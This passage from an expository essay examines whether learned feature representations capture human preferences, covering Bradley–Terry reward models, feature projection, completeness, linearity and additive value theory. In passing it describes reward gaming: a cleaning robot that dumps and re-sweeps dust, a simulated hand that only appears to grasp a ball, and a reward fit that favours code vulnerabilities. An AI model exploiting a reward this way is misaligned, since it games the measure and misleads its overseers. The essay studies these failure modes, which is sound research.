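# Do learned features capture everything that matters to human preferences?

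## Features, weighted preferences and projection

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. AI developers use it because most goals are hard to write down as a formula. Hardly anyone could state exactly what makes one chat assistant reply better than another, but a person who reads two replies can usually say which is better. The developer collects many of these judgements, fits a numerical score to them, and then trains the assistant to produce replies that score well. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives it as the prime example of the predominant approach to aligning advanced AI systems, or making them act as people want.

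Much of preference learning, inside RLHF and outside it, follows one recipe:

1. Describe each option X by a vector of features, φ(X).
2. Show people pairs of options and record which one they prefer.
3. Fit a weight vector w, one number per feature, so that the options people chose tend to have the higher weighted sum w·φ(X).
4. Keep the features that turn out to be important, discard the rest, and search for options that score as high as possible on what remains.

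Not every system carries out all of step 4. An ordinary reward model keeps all its features and goes straight to the search. Discarding features is appealing because a representation may hold thousands of numbers, most of which have nothing to do with what anyone wants. But if people care about a property that the remaining features miss, that property can affect the score only through whichever of those features happen to correlate with it.

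### Describing the options

A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as the accuracy or length of a reply, and the representation φ(X) is the vector of all the features by which a system describes X. Take an assistant that has to choose between two replies to a question about the user's colleague. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, length counts hundreds of words, and privacy is 1 if the reply keeps the colleague's personal details out of it and 0 if it gives them away. Suppose that the true value of a reply, the thing users' preferences really follow, is 2·accuracy + 0·length + 1·privacy. (These users don't mind length either way.)

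| | Accuracy | Length | Privacy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| Reply A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reply B | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

Reply A is fully accurate but long and indiscreet. Reply B is slightly inaccurate but protects the colleague, and on balance it is better.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, specified thirteen features of assistant replies, including factuality, readability, relevance and excessive length, and had a language model score every reply on each. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, have language models draft the features. One plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and their conversation produces a small set of features written as Python functions. For the task of setting pandemic lockdown rules, these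 might be the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the current rules and the hospital capacity. In a neural reward model, by contrast, φ(X) is a long vector of activations inside the network, and nobody names the features. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise start from unnamed features, the 4,096 entries of a language encoder's output vector.

Privacy is a plausible feature to leave out. Go and colleagues' thirteen features do not include it, though a broad one like helpfulness may pick up part of it. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons to choose either option in a pair, then condense those reasons into a few named dimensions. When they applied this method to moral dilemmas, privacy was one of the dimensions.

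### From comparisons to weights

Step 3 needs a rule that connects values to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers X to Y a logistic function of the difference in their value:

Pr(X preferred to Y) = σ(w·φ(X) − w·φ(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal values give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Reply B leads reply A by 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. The model therefore predicts that about 65 in 100 users will prefer B, and it treats the other 35 users' preference for A as noise.

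The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. A feature on which the options agree therefore has no effect, and neither does adding the same constant to every score. The overall size of the weights does matter. Doubling them to 4, 0 and 2 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises B's lead to 1.2 and its predicted share to about 0.77. So w reflects how consistently people choose as well as what they choose.

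To fit w, the developer finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log σ(w·(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))) over all comparisons. This is logistic regression on feature differences. Each comparison moves w in the direction of φ(chosen) − φ(rejected), scaled by one minus the probability that the current weights give to the actual choice. Comparisons that the weights already predict correctly and with confidence therefore have little effect on w, while those they get wrong are scaled up the most.

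A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons in this way to score options. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, not a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drop Bradley–Terry in the half of their experiments where a language model supplies the preference labels. There they assume that the choices contain no noise and solve directly for weights that fit those choices. They still use the weighted sum w·φ(X), which does not depend on the logistic curve's assumption about how noisy choices are.

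### Keeping the important features

Projection onto important features replaces φ(X) by its component in the subspace of features judged to matter. Let the columns of a matrix V be the important directions. The orthogonal projection

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

sends φ(X) to the nearest point of the subspace those columns span. What is left over, φ(X) − Pφ(X), lies at right angles to the subspace, and the method throws it away. Where the important directions are simply some of the named features, P is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each feature that stays and a 0 for each one that goes.

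How much does this cost? P is symmetric, so

w·φ(X) − w·Pφ(X) = (w − Pw)·φ(X),

and that is zero for every possible φ(X) exactly when Pw = w, in other words when all of the weight lies inside the subspace. Remove length from the example and w = (2, 0, 1) stays as it was. The replies shrink to (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 1), and their values are still 2 and 2.6. No harm done. Remove privacy instead and the weights become (2, 0, 0). Reply A keeps its 2, and reply B drops to 1.6.

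A system that represented only accuracy and length from the start gets the same result. Even with the correct weights, 2 for accuracy and 0 for length, it ranks A first and predicts that about 60% of users will agree, when about 35% do. The error comes from its incomplete list of features.

The main reason to accept this risk is that fitting weights over every feature has risks too. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and also comes earlier in the alphabet, and a Bradley–Terry model over a common feature space treats both as equally plausible reasons for the choice. With thousands of features and only a few dozen choices, the model will give a good deal of weight to alphabetical order. Their remedy, called domain projection, fits weights only on the named dimensions (ten each for moral dilemmas and films)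 and ignores every other component of the 4,096. In experiments with 450 participants on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, domain projection predicted held-out choices significantly better than projection onto random directions.

The ten dimensions captured only about 14–17% of the variance in how the options differed, and fifteen dimensions captured 6% for free-form replies from language models. The discarded variance may consist almost entirely of differences that people don't care about. The percentages can't show whether it does, because they measure how much the options differ, not how much those differences matter to people.

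Go and colleagues use a gentler version of step 4. They add a regularisation penalty to the logistic regression to keep only the most important features, then generate several replies and pick the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). With sixteen candidates per prompt, the reply their model picked on one dataset beat a randomly drawn candidate 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a standard reward model built on the same language model. On a second dataset the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference within measurement error. Another language model, Claude 2, judged the replies in place of people. By its judgments, a handful of sensible features can match or beat an opaque vector, though Claude 2 could share blind spots with the models that scored the features.

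There is also a theoretical case for projection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-n sampling in a model where the true weight vector lies wholly inside a low-dimensional subspace, and the learned weights are correct inside that subspace but arbitrary outside it. Any learned weight outside the subspace is then pure error, so the best option is to project it away. This follows, but the model assumes that the subspace contains everything that matters. The paper describes its set-up as a simplified abstraction and notes that the subspace is unknown in general settings.

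### Where the linear form comes from

A weighted sum is one of several ways to combine features, and its prominence in this field comes largely from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They wanted a machine to learn tasks like highway driving by watching an expert. Drivers trade off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed and distance from pedestrians, among other things, and Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could write down how much weight each should get. So they assumed that the expert's reward in a state s is w*·φ(s), with known features φ and unknown weights w*.

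If reward is linear in the features φ, the expected total reward of any policy (a rule for acting) is w* times the policy's expected feature totals. A learner whose totals come within ε of the expert's will therefore get within ε of the expert's reward, for any w* of bounded size, without having to learn w*. This guarantee depends on φ expressing the true reward. Abbeel and Ng also covered the case where the true reward has a residual that the features do not express. The learner then falls short of the expert by at most an amount of the order of the largest residual, which they call graceful degradation. In the reply example, leaving out privacy makes the residual reach 1, which is more than the gap of 0.6 between the two replies, so the bound would not rule out choosing the worse reply.

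*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) still described the state of the art in robotics as rewards linear in a set of features. These features were usually hand-coded, such as collision avoidance and keeping speed, and the paper warned that they must be expressive enough to model human intent.

Neural reward models still score responses with a weighted sum of features because of how developers build them. In the typical design, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the final hidden state h into a single number, w·h + b. Models of this kind range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The two reward models in *CRISP* (2026), which concerns cultural propriety, also have this last layer. If we take h as φ(X), the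 score is a weighted sum of features plus a constant b, which cancels in any comparison. A preference then amounts to a direction in feature space, which is how *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) treats it.

It is hard to conclude much from this because training usually changes h along with w, as it does in CRISP, so the network can adjust its features until a weighted sum fits the comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* that φ can be read off the final transformer layer after training, and the reward is then linear in it. This would be equally true of a terrible reward model, because the linearity comes from the architecture, so it is no evidence that human preferences are linear in any features.

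Theorists keep the weighted sum because they can prove things about it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a reward linear in known, fixed features φ. They show that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons, at least in the directions that the comparisons cover. (This is another reason to cut features, since a smaller d requires less data.) They note in a footnote that real systems keep training φ and that they hold it fixed for simplicity. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, call linear rewards standard and a tractable baseline, and suggest that an extra error term could account for whatever the linear class misses.

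Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020) offer a more ambitious defence in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*. They argue that features can be as complex as one likes, so any nonlinearity can go into the features. If users care about privacy only to the extent that a reply is accurate, adding the product of accuracy and privacy as a fourth feature makes the value a weighted sum again. This is correct, but φ now has to contain the right combinations of features as well as the right individual features.

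### The two halves of the assumption

Completeness is the claim that φ(X) contains every feature that affects the preferences in question. Linearity is the claim that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(X). If a method projects the features, completeness must hold for Pφ(X) as well as φ(X).

Robotics researchers already treat completeness and linearity as separate criteria for a representation. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) takes four criteria from a survey by Bobu and colleagues, including completeness, simplicity and minimality. Simplicity is the paper's term for linearity, the ability to recover a user's preferences by linear transformations. Minimality is the ability of a representation to fit into few dimensions, which projection is meant to achieve and which is in tension with completeness.

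The assumptions that the features are complete and that preferences are linear in them can fail independently. In the reply example, preferences are linear by construction, but the system with only accuracy and length still picks the wrong reply because it lacks privacy. If users had cared about privacy only in accurate replies, a system with all three features could also have picked the wrong reply, because it would have lacked the product of accuracy and privacy.

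## What it means for a representation to contain every important feature

A representation φ is complete for a person if they are indifferent between any two options X and X′ with φ(X) = φ(X′), even if the options differ in other ways. Equivalently, the person's value for an option is a function of its features, v(X) = g(φ(X)). Completeness allows g to be any function, so it doesn't have to be linear.

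### The equal-features test

Two more replies to the question about the colleague, C and D, are both fully accurate and 200 words long, but only D keeps the colleague's details private. With the weights from the earlier example (2 for accuracy, 0 for length, 1 for privacy), C is worth 2 and D is worth 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that about 73% of users will prefer D. A system that represents only accuracy and length gives both replies the vector (1, 2), so it has to predict 50%. Changing the weights, collecting more comparisons, or replacing the weighted sum with a neural network won't help, because any function gives the same output for the same input.

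One such pair refutes completeness, but testing more pairs can never prove it, because the next pair may differ in something nobody has thought to vary.

Completeness can also be treated as a matter of degree, just as *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends treating the match between two systems' representations as a spectrum. A natural measure of incompleteness is the largest difference in value between two options with equal features. In the example, that difference is 1. If privacy had a weight of 0.01, leaving it out would still make φ incomplete, but hardly anyone would notice.

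*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) describes the same limit in terms of functions. The space of possible reward functions is infinite-dimensional, so an arbitrary reward may take infinitely many basis functions to write down. A finite list of features therefore can't express some rewards, however powerful the model that uses them. A neural network that takes only accuracy and length as inputs can express any combination of the two, including products and thresholds, but it can't express a reward that distinguishes C from D.

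### Present, readable, learnable

Letting φ(X) be the whole text of the reply trivially passes the equal-features test. Two identical texts in answer to the same question are the same reply, so no one could prefer one to the other. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) call the robotic version of this the identity representation, in which the robot uses its raw sensor readings unchanged. In theory, the readings capture everything the person responds to, provided the sensors can detect it. But learning a reward from them that works in new environments takes a massive amount of varied data, which is burdensome for people to provide.

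So when someone claims that a representation contains privacy, they could mean any of these:

- Privacy is *present*: replies that differ in privacy get different vectors.
- Privacy is *readable*: a simple function, such as a weighted sum, computes it from φ(X).
- Privacy is *learnable*: the available comparisons determine how much weight it should get.

The equal-features test checks only whether a representation contains the important information. Raw text passes the test, even though no weighted sum of its character codes can show whether a reply mentions a colleague's illness.

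For readability, Bobu, Peng and colleagues propose a score that compares the robot's representation φ_R with the human's, φ_H:

score = −min_F Σ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

The sum is the error that remains after the best linear map F translates the robot's features into the human's. The last term adds λ for every dimension, to discourage the robot from carrying irrelevant features that correlate with the important ones. The map is linear because a good representation is meant to save human labels, and training a flexible network would take a large number of them, though it could recover far more. Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their presence. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* trained agents on human judgements of actions described in text, covering ten aspects of value such as honesty and fairness, and found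 that human-like representations supported learning those values safely.

Learnability depends on the comparisons as well as on φ. Suppose φ contains accuracy, length and privacy, but in every recorded pair the two replies protect the colleague equally well. Privacy then cancels out of every difference, and any weight on it fits the data as well as any other. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, build this limit into their measure of error, which is the average over the recorded pairs of

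((ŵ − w)·(φ(X) − φ(X′)))²,

where ŵ is the fitted weight vector and w the true one. If privacy never varies within a pair, this error can be zero while the fitted weight on privacy is wildly wrong.

Even on this forgiving measure, the best achievable error scales as d/n for d features and n comparisons (the square of Zhu and colleagues' rate), so a representation with fewer features needs fewer comparisons. A robot given a feature for a cup's distance from a laptop could quickly tell why a person steers the cup around the laptop, while a robot that learns from the raw state might conclude that the person likes curved paths. But somebody has to choose that feature in advance, and Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues consider it impossible to list every relevant feature for most real-world tasks.

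Compression may help less than this suggests, though. Yao and colleagues show that if only k of the d features have any weight, the best achievable error scales as k·log(d/k)/n. If ten of 4,096 features matter, the numerator falls from 4,096 to about 60, ignoring constants, and going up to a million features only raises it to about 115. A developer who expects few features to matter can therefore use a very long list, which is less likely to omit something than a short one. However, the estimator that Yao and colleagues prove optimal has to search through every possible set of k features, which is computationally intractable in general, although a practical substitute comes close under conditions on the comparisons. The result also helps only if the important properties have features of their own. Raw text has no feature for privacy, only countless combinations of characters that reveal or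 conceal something, so k would be enormous.

### Does value learning need a bottleneck?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the case for few dimensions much further by proposing that human values are learnable only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of narrow channels. The post responds to the common worry that human values are too complicated and inconsistent for a machine to learn. It argues that lossy compression would produce the inconsistency and also make the signal simple enough to infer. If a high-dimensional reward vector drove behaviour directly, the post argues, nobody could collect enough data to learn it.

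The numbers come from a theorem in Abbeel and Ng's paper on apprenticeship learning. To come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ, Abbeel and Ng show that it suffices to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features and γ sets how far ahead the learner looks. With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
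|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing the number of dimensions from 1,000 to ten cuts the requirement by a factor of nearly 200. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations.

This doesn't follow, because the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough. It doesn't show that fewer would fail. And a later analysis needs far fewer. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound for a related algorithm in which k appears only inside the logarithm, and they believe that the same analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too. On their bound, going from ten features to 1,000 less than doubles the number of demonstrations. Both theorems also assume that the learner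 already has the features. They put a price on learning the weights, and the cost of finding a complete φ in the first place appears in neither. (The post does describe itself as confident in the direction and not in the numbers.)

A commenter offered a different kind of evidence for the bottleneck. Researchers have found that language models trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, can start behaving badly in unrelated ways, such as giving false medical advice. One or a few directions in the model's activations often control this change. The commenter suggested that if a single direction covers so much of morality, morality may have few dimensions.

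Another commenter objected that the direction works only because the model has already learned what goodness is. A model probably also has one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The direction picks out a concept whose content is elsewhere in the network, so the number of directions doesn't predict how much data it takes to learn the concept from scratch. The first side agreed that the content must be in the weights and tried to bound its size. Some models with 8 billion parameters hold a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else they have learned, so the approximation fits in 8 gigabytes, a loose upper bound that is far more than ten numbers.

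The objection seems right. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a construction that shows why dimension alone isn't enough to judge a representation. Let φ(X) have a single feature, "goodness", equal to the value the person places on X. This representation is complete, preferences are linear in it, and it has the lowest possible dimension. But it is useless for finding out what the person values, since anyone who could compute φ would already know. Lang and Forré therefore want features that are easier to specify than the values themselves. Likewise, a direction in a language model makes a convenient φ if the model's concept of goodness matches people's, but a small subspace is no evidence that it does.

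In some settings, a bottleneck demonstrably loses nothing. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) insert a fixed projection into a reinforcement learning agent. They prove, under a linearity assumption, that the agent can still express the optimal value function if the projection has more dimensions than that function's intrinsic rank. But such a task specifies the reward, and the agent can train its encoder to put what it needs into the subspace. A developer who projects human preferences doesn't know the reward or the rank.

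The post suggests a way to measure the rank. If only about ten dimensions matter, the accuracy of predicted choices should stop improving after roughly 150 comparisons. But accuracy would also level off if the model had learned all it could from an incomplete φ, with the remaining errors coming from the missing features.

### Complete for which options, for whom and when

The result of the equal-features test depends on which options are available, because the test compares every pair of them. Bobu, Peng and colleagues recall a standard example in which a designer rewards a cleaning robot for the amount of dust it collects. Suppose the floor has three units of dust on it and the robot can only choose a route. Two routes that collect the same amount leave the floor equally clean, so the owner is indifferent between them. The robot drops no dust on any route, so the amount it drops looks irrelevant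 as a feature, and a system that left it out would lose nothing.

Suppose the robot can now empty its dustbin. It can sweep up all three units of dust, or it can sweep up one unit, tip it out and sweep it up again until it has collected three in total. Both options score 3 on dust collected, but the second leaves two units on the floor. The best policy for this reward is to keep dumping and sweeping indefinitely. The owner's wishes haven't changed, but the new option makes a previously irrelevant feature matter, so the representation is no longer complete. A representation that is complete for one set of options is complete for every subset of it, but may be incomplete for a larger set, and an AI system gains options as it becomes more capable.

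Which features matter also depends on the person. Yao and colleagues imagine a buyer who chooses between smartphones by price, camera quality and interface, and hardly cares where they are made. For a buyer who is boycotting a country, the place of manufacture may matter more than anything else. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* likewise makes the features a coffee-making robot needs, such as the brand and flavour of the coffee and the orientation of the cup, depend on what its user cares about. Pooling many people's choices can hide these differences. If half of the users like long replies and the other half like short ones equally strongly, their choices between a long reply and a short one split evenly. The pooled data then look just like data from users who don't care about length, so a representation without length passes the test for the group, even though it fails for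 each member because it lacks a feature they care about.

Values also change. The bottleneck post quotes several writers on this, including Yampolskiy, who calls human values "inconsistent and dynamic". A user who has never thought about privacy may start to care about it a great deal after a leak. Whether a representation is complete therefore depends on the options, the person and the time. Data from last year's users choosing among last year's replies can support a claim of completeness only for those users and replies at that time.

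### What people believe they are judging

So far we have assumed that the person knows which features each option has. Lang and Forré drop this assumption. They cite an early experiment in which human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour. The error came from their false belief about what the hand had done, not from their values.

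A human belief model describes this with two feature vectors. The vector φ(X) contains the features that behaviour X really has, and β(o) contains the features that the person believes are present after observing o. The true value is w·φ(X), but the feedback follows w·β(o), with the same weights w. If the developer knows φ and β, when can they work out the true values from the feedback?

The answer is linear coverage: every vector φ(X) that can occur must be a weighted sum of the believed vectors β(o). Suppose φ(X) = Σ z_o β(o) for some coefficients z_o. Multiplying both sides by w gives

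w·φ(X) = Σ z_o (w·β(o)),

and everything on the right is either known or directly observed. (Lang and Forré call a belief model that leaves no ambiguity "complete", which is a different property from the completeness of φ.) For simplicity they assume that people can report the number w·β(o), and treat comparisons in an appendix.

One of their examples concerns stories for a child called Alice. Four features matter, and Alice scores four stories:

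| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The four rows are linearly independent, so every possible story's features are a linear combination of them, and the equations have a single solution: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear telling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Prior knowledge can replace missing data. If Alice knew that a child's weight on scariness is always the negative of the weight on moral lessons, she could skip the third story.

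In another example, the features are code vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator scores four blocks of code, one of which is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. That block's true feature vector is (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator believes it is (0, 0, 0, 1). Since the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, the feedback doesn't constrain that feature's weight, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the scores perfectly.

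A developer who ignored beliefs and fitted the scores to the true features would do no better. The other three blocks determine the weight on validity, and the flawed block gets exactly the score that validity alone would earn. The developer would therefore conclude that the weight on vulnerabilities is zero and discard as unimportant a feature that φ contained. If the data include one more block, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, the believed vectors cover all four dimensions. The developer can use them to recover the right weights even though the misjudged block is still in the data.

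All of this requires knowing what the evaluator believed, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They therefore require only a covering model, which has its own features, φ̂ and β̂. The model is adequate if a single linear map turns φ̂ into φ and β̂ into β, even if nobody knows the map. They suggest taking φ̂ from the internal activations of a capable language model, partly because sparse autoencoders already map such activations linearly to features that people can interpret. For β̂, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator. They report no experiments, and they call this last step the most speculative part of the proposal because a model can imitate a person in its output without representing the person's beliefs internally.

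The proposal requires human features to be linearly readable from the activations, not just present in them. To guarantee the right values, a covering model must also satisfy linear coverage in its own features. If the activation vectors span all 4,096 dimensions of a model's activation space, and nothing is known in advance about the weights, linear coverage requires at least 4,096 evaluated observations, compared with four for Alice's stories.

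## When preferences are a weighted sum of features

Linearity alone rules nothing out. We can take any value function v and add v(X) to φ(X) as one more feature. Preferences are then linear in φ, with a weight of 1 on the new feature and 0 on all the others. (Lang and Forré's "goodness" feature uses the same trick.) If there are finitely many options, we could also give each option its own feature, which is 1 for that option and 0 for the rest, and set its weight to the option's value. This weighted sum can fit any preferences, but it can't predict anything about an option that nobody has judged yet.

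So linearity only becomes a real claim once someone has fixed φ, and then it can easily be false.

### Buying linearity with more features

The usual fix is to add features to φ, either products of features, such as accuracy times privacy, or thresholds. For example, if users don't mind length until a reply passes 500 words, a feature for whether the reply is over 500 words captures this.

Adding products of features to the weighted sum requires more data. Ten binary features have 45 pairwise products, which makes 55 features in total. Including products of three or more brings the total to 1,023, and a weighted sum of all of them, plus a constant that cancels in comparisons, can express any function of the original ten. The best achievable error scales as d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, so reaching the same accuracy as with ten features takes 5.5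 times as many comparisons with 55 features and about 100 times as many with 1,023.

Gopalakrishnan and Soni rely on this repair but don't explore the complexity of the features, which they call a separate issue. Their experiments start with 200 binary features, about 20 of which matter to any one user. Including the pairwise products would add another 19,900. If still only 20 features mattered, Yao and colleagues' sparse rate implies that learning would take roughly three times as many comparisons, which is tolerable. But someone would have to know that pairwise products are enough. The experiments can't show whether the products are needed, because the simulated users were built to have linear preferences.

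### When separate contributions add up

Between a weighted sum and an arbitrary function lies the additive value function,

v(X) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each feature counts through a curve of its own. Suppose users like replies of about 300 words and dislike longer and shorter ones equally. Then f could be −(length − 3)², with length in hundreds of words. This is additive but not linear in length. Decision analysts use such curves routinely. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) describes a study in which analysts had project teams agree on the shape of each curve (linear, concave, convex or s-shaped), then weighted the curves and added them up.

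Additivity is a weaker assumption than linearity in the raw features, but it still greatly reduces the data needed. With ten features and ten thresholds for each, 100 threshold features can approximate any additive function. Without additivity, the developer might need a separate value for each of the 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) combinations of levels.

The economist Gerard Debreu gave the classic conditions for an additive function to exist in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and Wakker (1988) extended his result in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. Suppose a person can rank all the options consistently, the features vary without gaps, the ranking is continuous, and at least three features matter. Then a continuous additive function represents the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies *coordinate independence*: when two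 options share the same value on some feature, changing that shared value never changes which option the person prefers.

Users violate this condition if, between two equally accurate replies, they prefer the longer one when both are right and the shorter one when both are wrong. Their preference about length then depends on accuracy, even though the two replies don't differ in accuracy.

The condition also holds for any group of shared features, because they can be changed one at a time. Decision analysts, following Keeney and Raiffa (1976), call this extended condition mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* describes it as the assumption that trade-offs among any subset of attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest.

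With only two features, independence doesn't guarantee that an additive function can represent the ranking. Let the value be x + y + xy², where x and y are zero or more. More of either feature is always better, so independence holds. The options (0, 1) and (1, 0) both score 1, and (1, 2) and (3, 1) both score 7. If an additive function represented this ranking, adding these two equalities and cancelling would force (0, 2) and (3, 0) to tie, but they score 2 and 3. The Thomsen condition, which Wakker's theorem requires in the two-feature case, rules out such rankings.

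These theorems have two gaps when it comes to preference learning. They don't cover binary features, because a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 doesn't vary without gaps. Gonzales notes that standard theories of additive utility exclude discrete variables for a closely related reason. Necessary and sufficient conditions do exist for finite sets of options, but they form an infinite sequence of axioms, and Wakker says there is no straightforward way to test them. (For binary features, additivity and linearity are the same thing, since a straight line passes through any two points.)

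The other gap is that the theorems concern rankings, while the Bradley–Terry model also uses the size of each difference in value. Suppose the value of a reply is accuracy times clarity, both greater than zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log(accuracy) + log(clarity), which ranks replies in the same order but changes the differences between them. For example, take two pairs of replies, all with clarity 1. In one pair accuracy is 1 and 0.5, and in the other it is 0.2 and 0.1. With the true values, the model predicts that about 62% of users prefer the better reply in the first pair and 52% in the second. With logarithms, it predicts 67% in both. Multiplying the logarithms by a constant would still give equal predictions for the two pairs.

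Wakker gives separate conditions for strength of preference. The main one is that strengths must combine. If a person prefers A to B at least as strongly as A′ to B′, and B to C at least as strongly as B′ to C′, then they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as A′ to C′. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith accepts, as Dyer does, that mutual preferential independence ensures additivity, but he objects to calling a function a "measurable additive value function" when the analysts who built it had said nothing about measurability. Similarly, checking that people's rankings are additive doesn't establish that a Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices.

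### The additive fallacy

In moral philosophy, Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a common style of argument that compares two cases differing in one factor and draws a general conclusion about that factor. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates it with an example from James Rachels. One man drowns his innocent cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems to have acted worse than the other. Rachels concluded that whether a doctor kills or lets die makes no moral difference in itself in euthanasia too. According to Kagan, this follows only if each factor adds the same amount of value whatever else is true.

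The same mistake is easy to make with preference data. Suppose a developer shows people pairs of wrong answers that differ only in privacy, and finds that nobody prefers either. If people care about privacy only in replies they might actually use, the result doesn't show whether privacy matters in accurate replies. A controlled comparison measures a feature's effect at one setting of the other features, and applying the result to other settings assumes additivity.

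Brown discusses a view that he attributes to Kant, on which happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. He gives the four combinations these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so no weighted sum of virtue and happiness fits the table.

One reply is to describe the cases differently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that a virtuous person's happiness is good because she has what she deserves, and a vicious person's happiness is worse because she doesn't. Let desert be 1 when virtue and happiness match, and 0 otherwise. Each value in the table is then 4·virtue + 2·desert, a weighted sum in which happiness has no separate weight. Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value, so if the values of the things we took to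 be ultimately valuable don't sum to the value of the whole, we should revise the list until they do.

Brown goes further and shows that some additive description is always available. Call the four combinations W₁ to W₄, in the order of their values 6, 4, 2 and 0, and let the parts be the propositions "not W₁", "not W₂", "not W₃" and "not W₄". Each combination makes three of these true. Giving the parts the values −2, 0, 2 and 4, in that order, reproduces the table. For example, W₁ makes the last three true, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The same method works for any finite set of two or more combinations, because it gives as many equations as unknowns.

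Brown considers the objection that this reverse engineering is cheating, since the values of the parts are supposed to explain the value of the whole. He replies that he is asking only whether the sums come out right. That is a fair answer to his question, but a preference learner needs the sums to come out right for options it hasn't seen. Assigning a separate value to each of the four combinations doesn't help it predict those, which is the same problem we had with giving every option its own feature. Schwarz's desert feature is more useful because it covers all four cases by itself and might apply to new ones. But a learner whose φ contains only virtue and happiness lacks that feature, and someone had to notice and understand the failure before they could invent it.

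### What a linear fit does with an interaction

Suppose a developer fits a weighted sum anyway, when the true value is the product x₁·x₂ of two independent binary features. For instance, x₁ could be 1 if a reply is accurate, and x₂ could be 1 if it answers the user's question. A reply is then worth 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the value by 1 when x₂ = 1 and by nothing when x₂ = 0. The least-squares weight on x₁ is the average of these effects over the data:

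w₁ = 1·Pr(x₂ = 1) + 0·Pr(x₂ = 0) = Pr(x₂ = 1).

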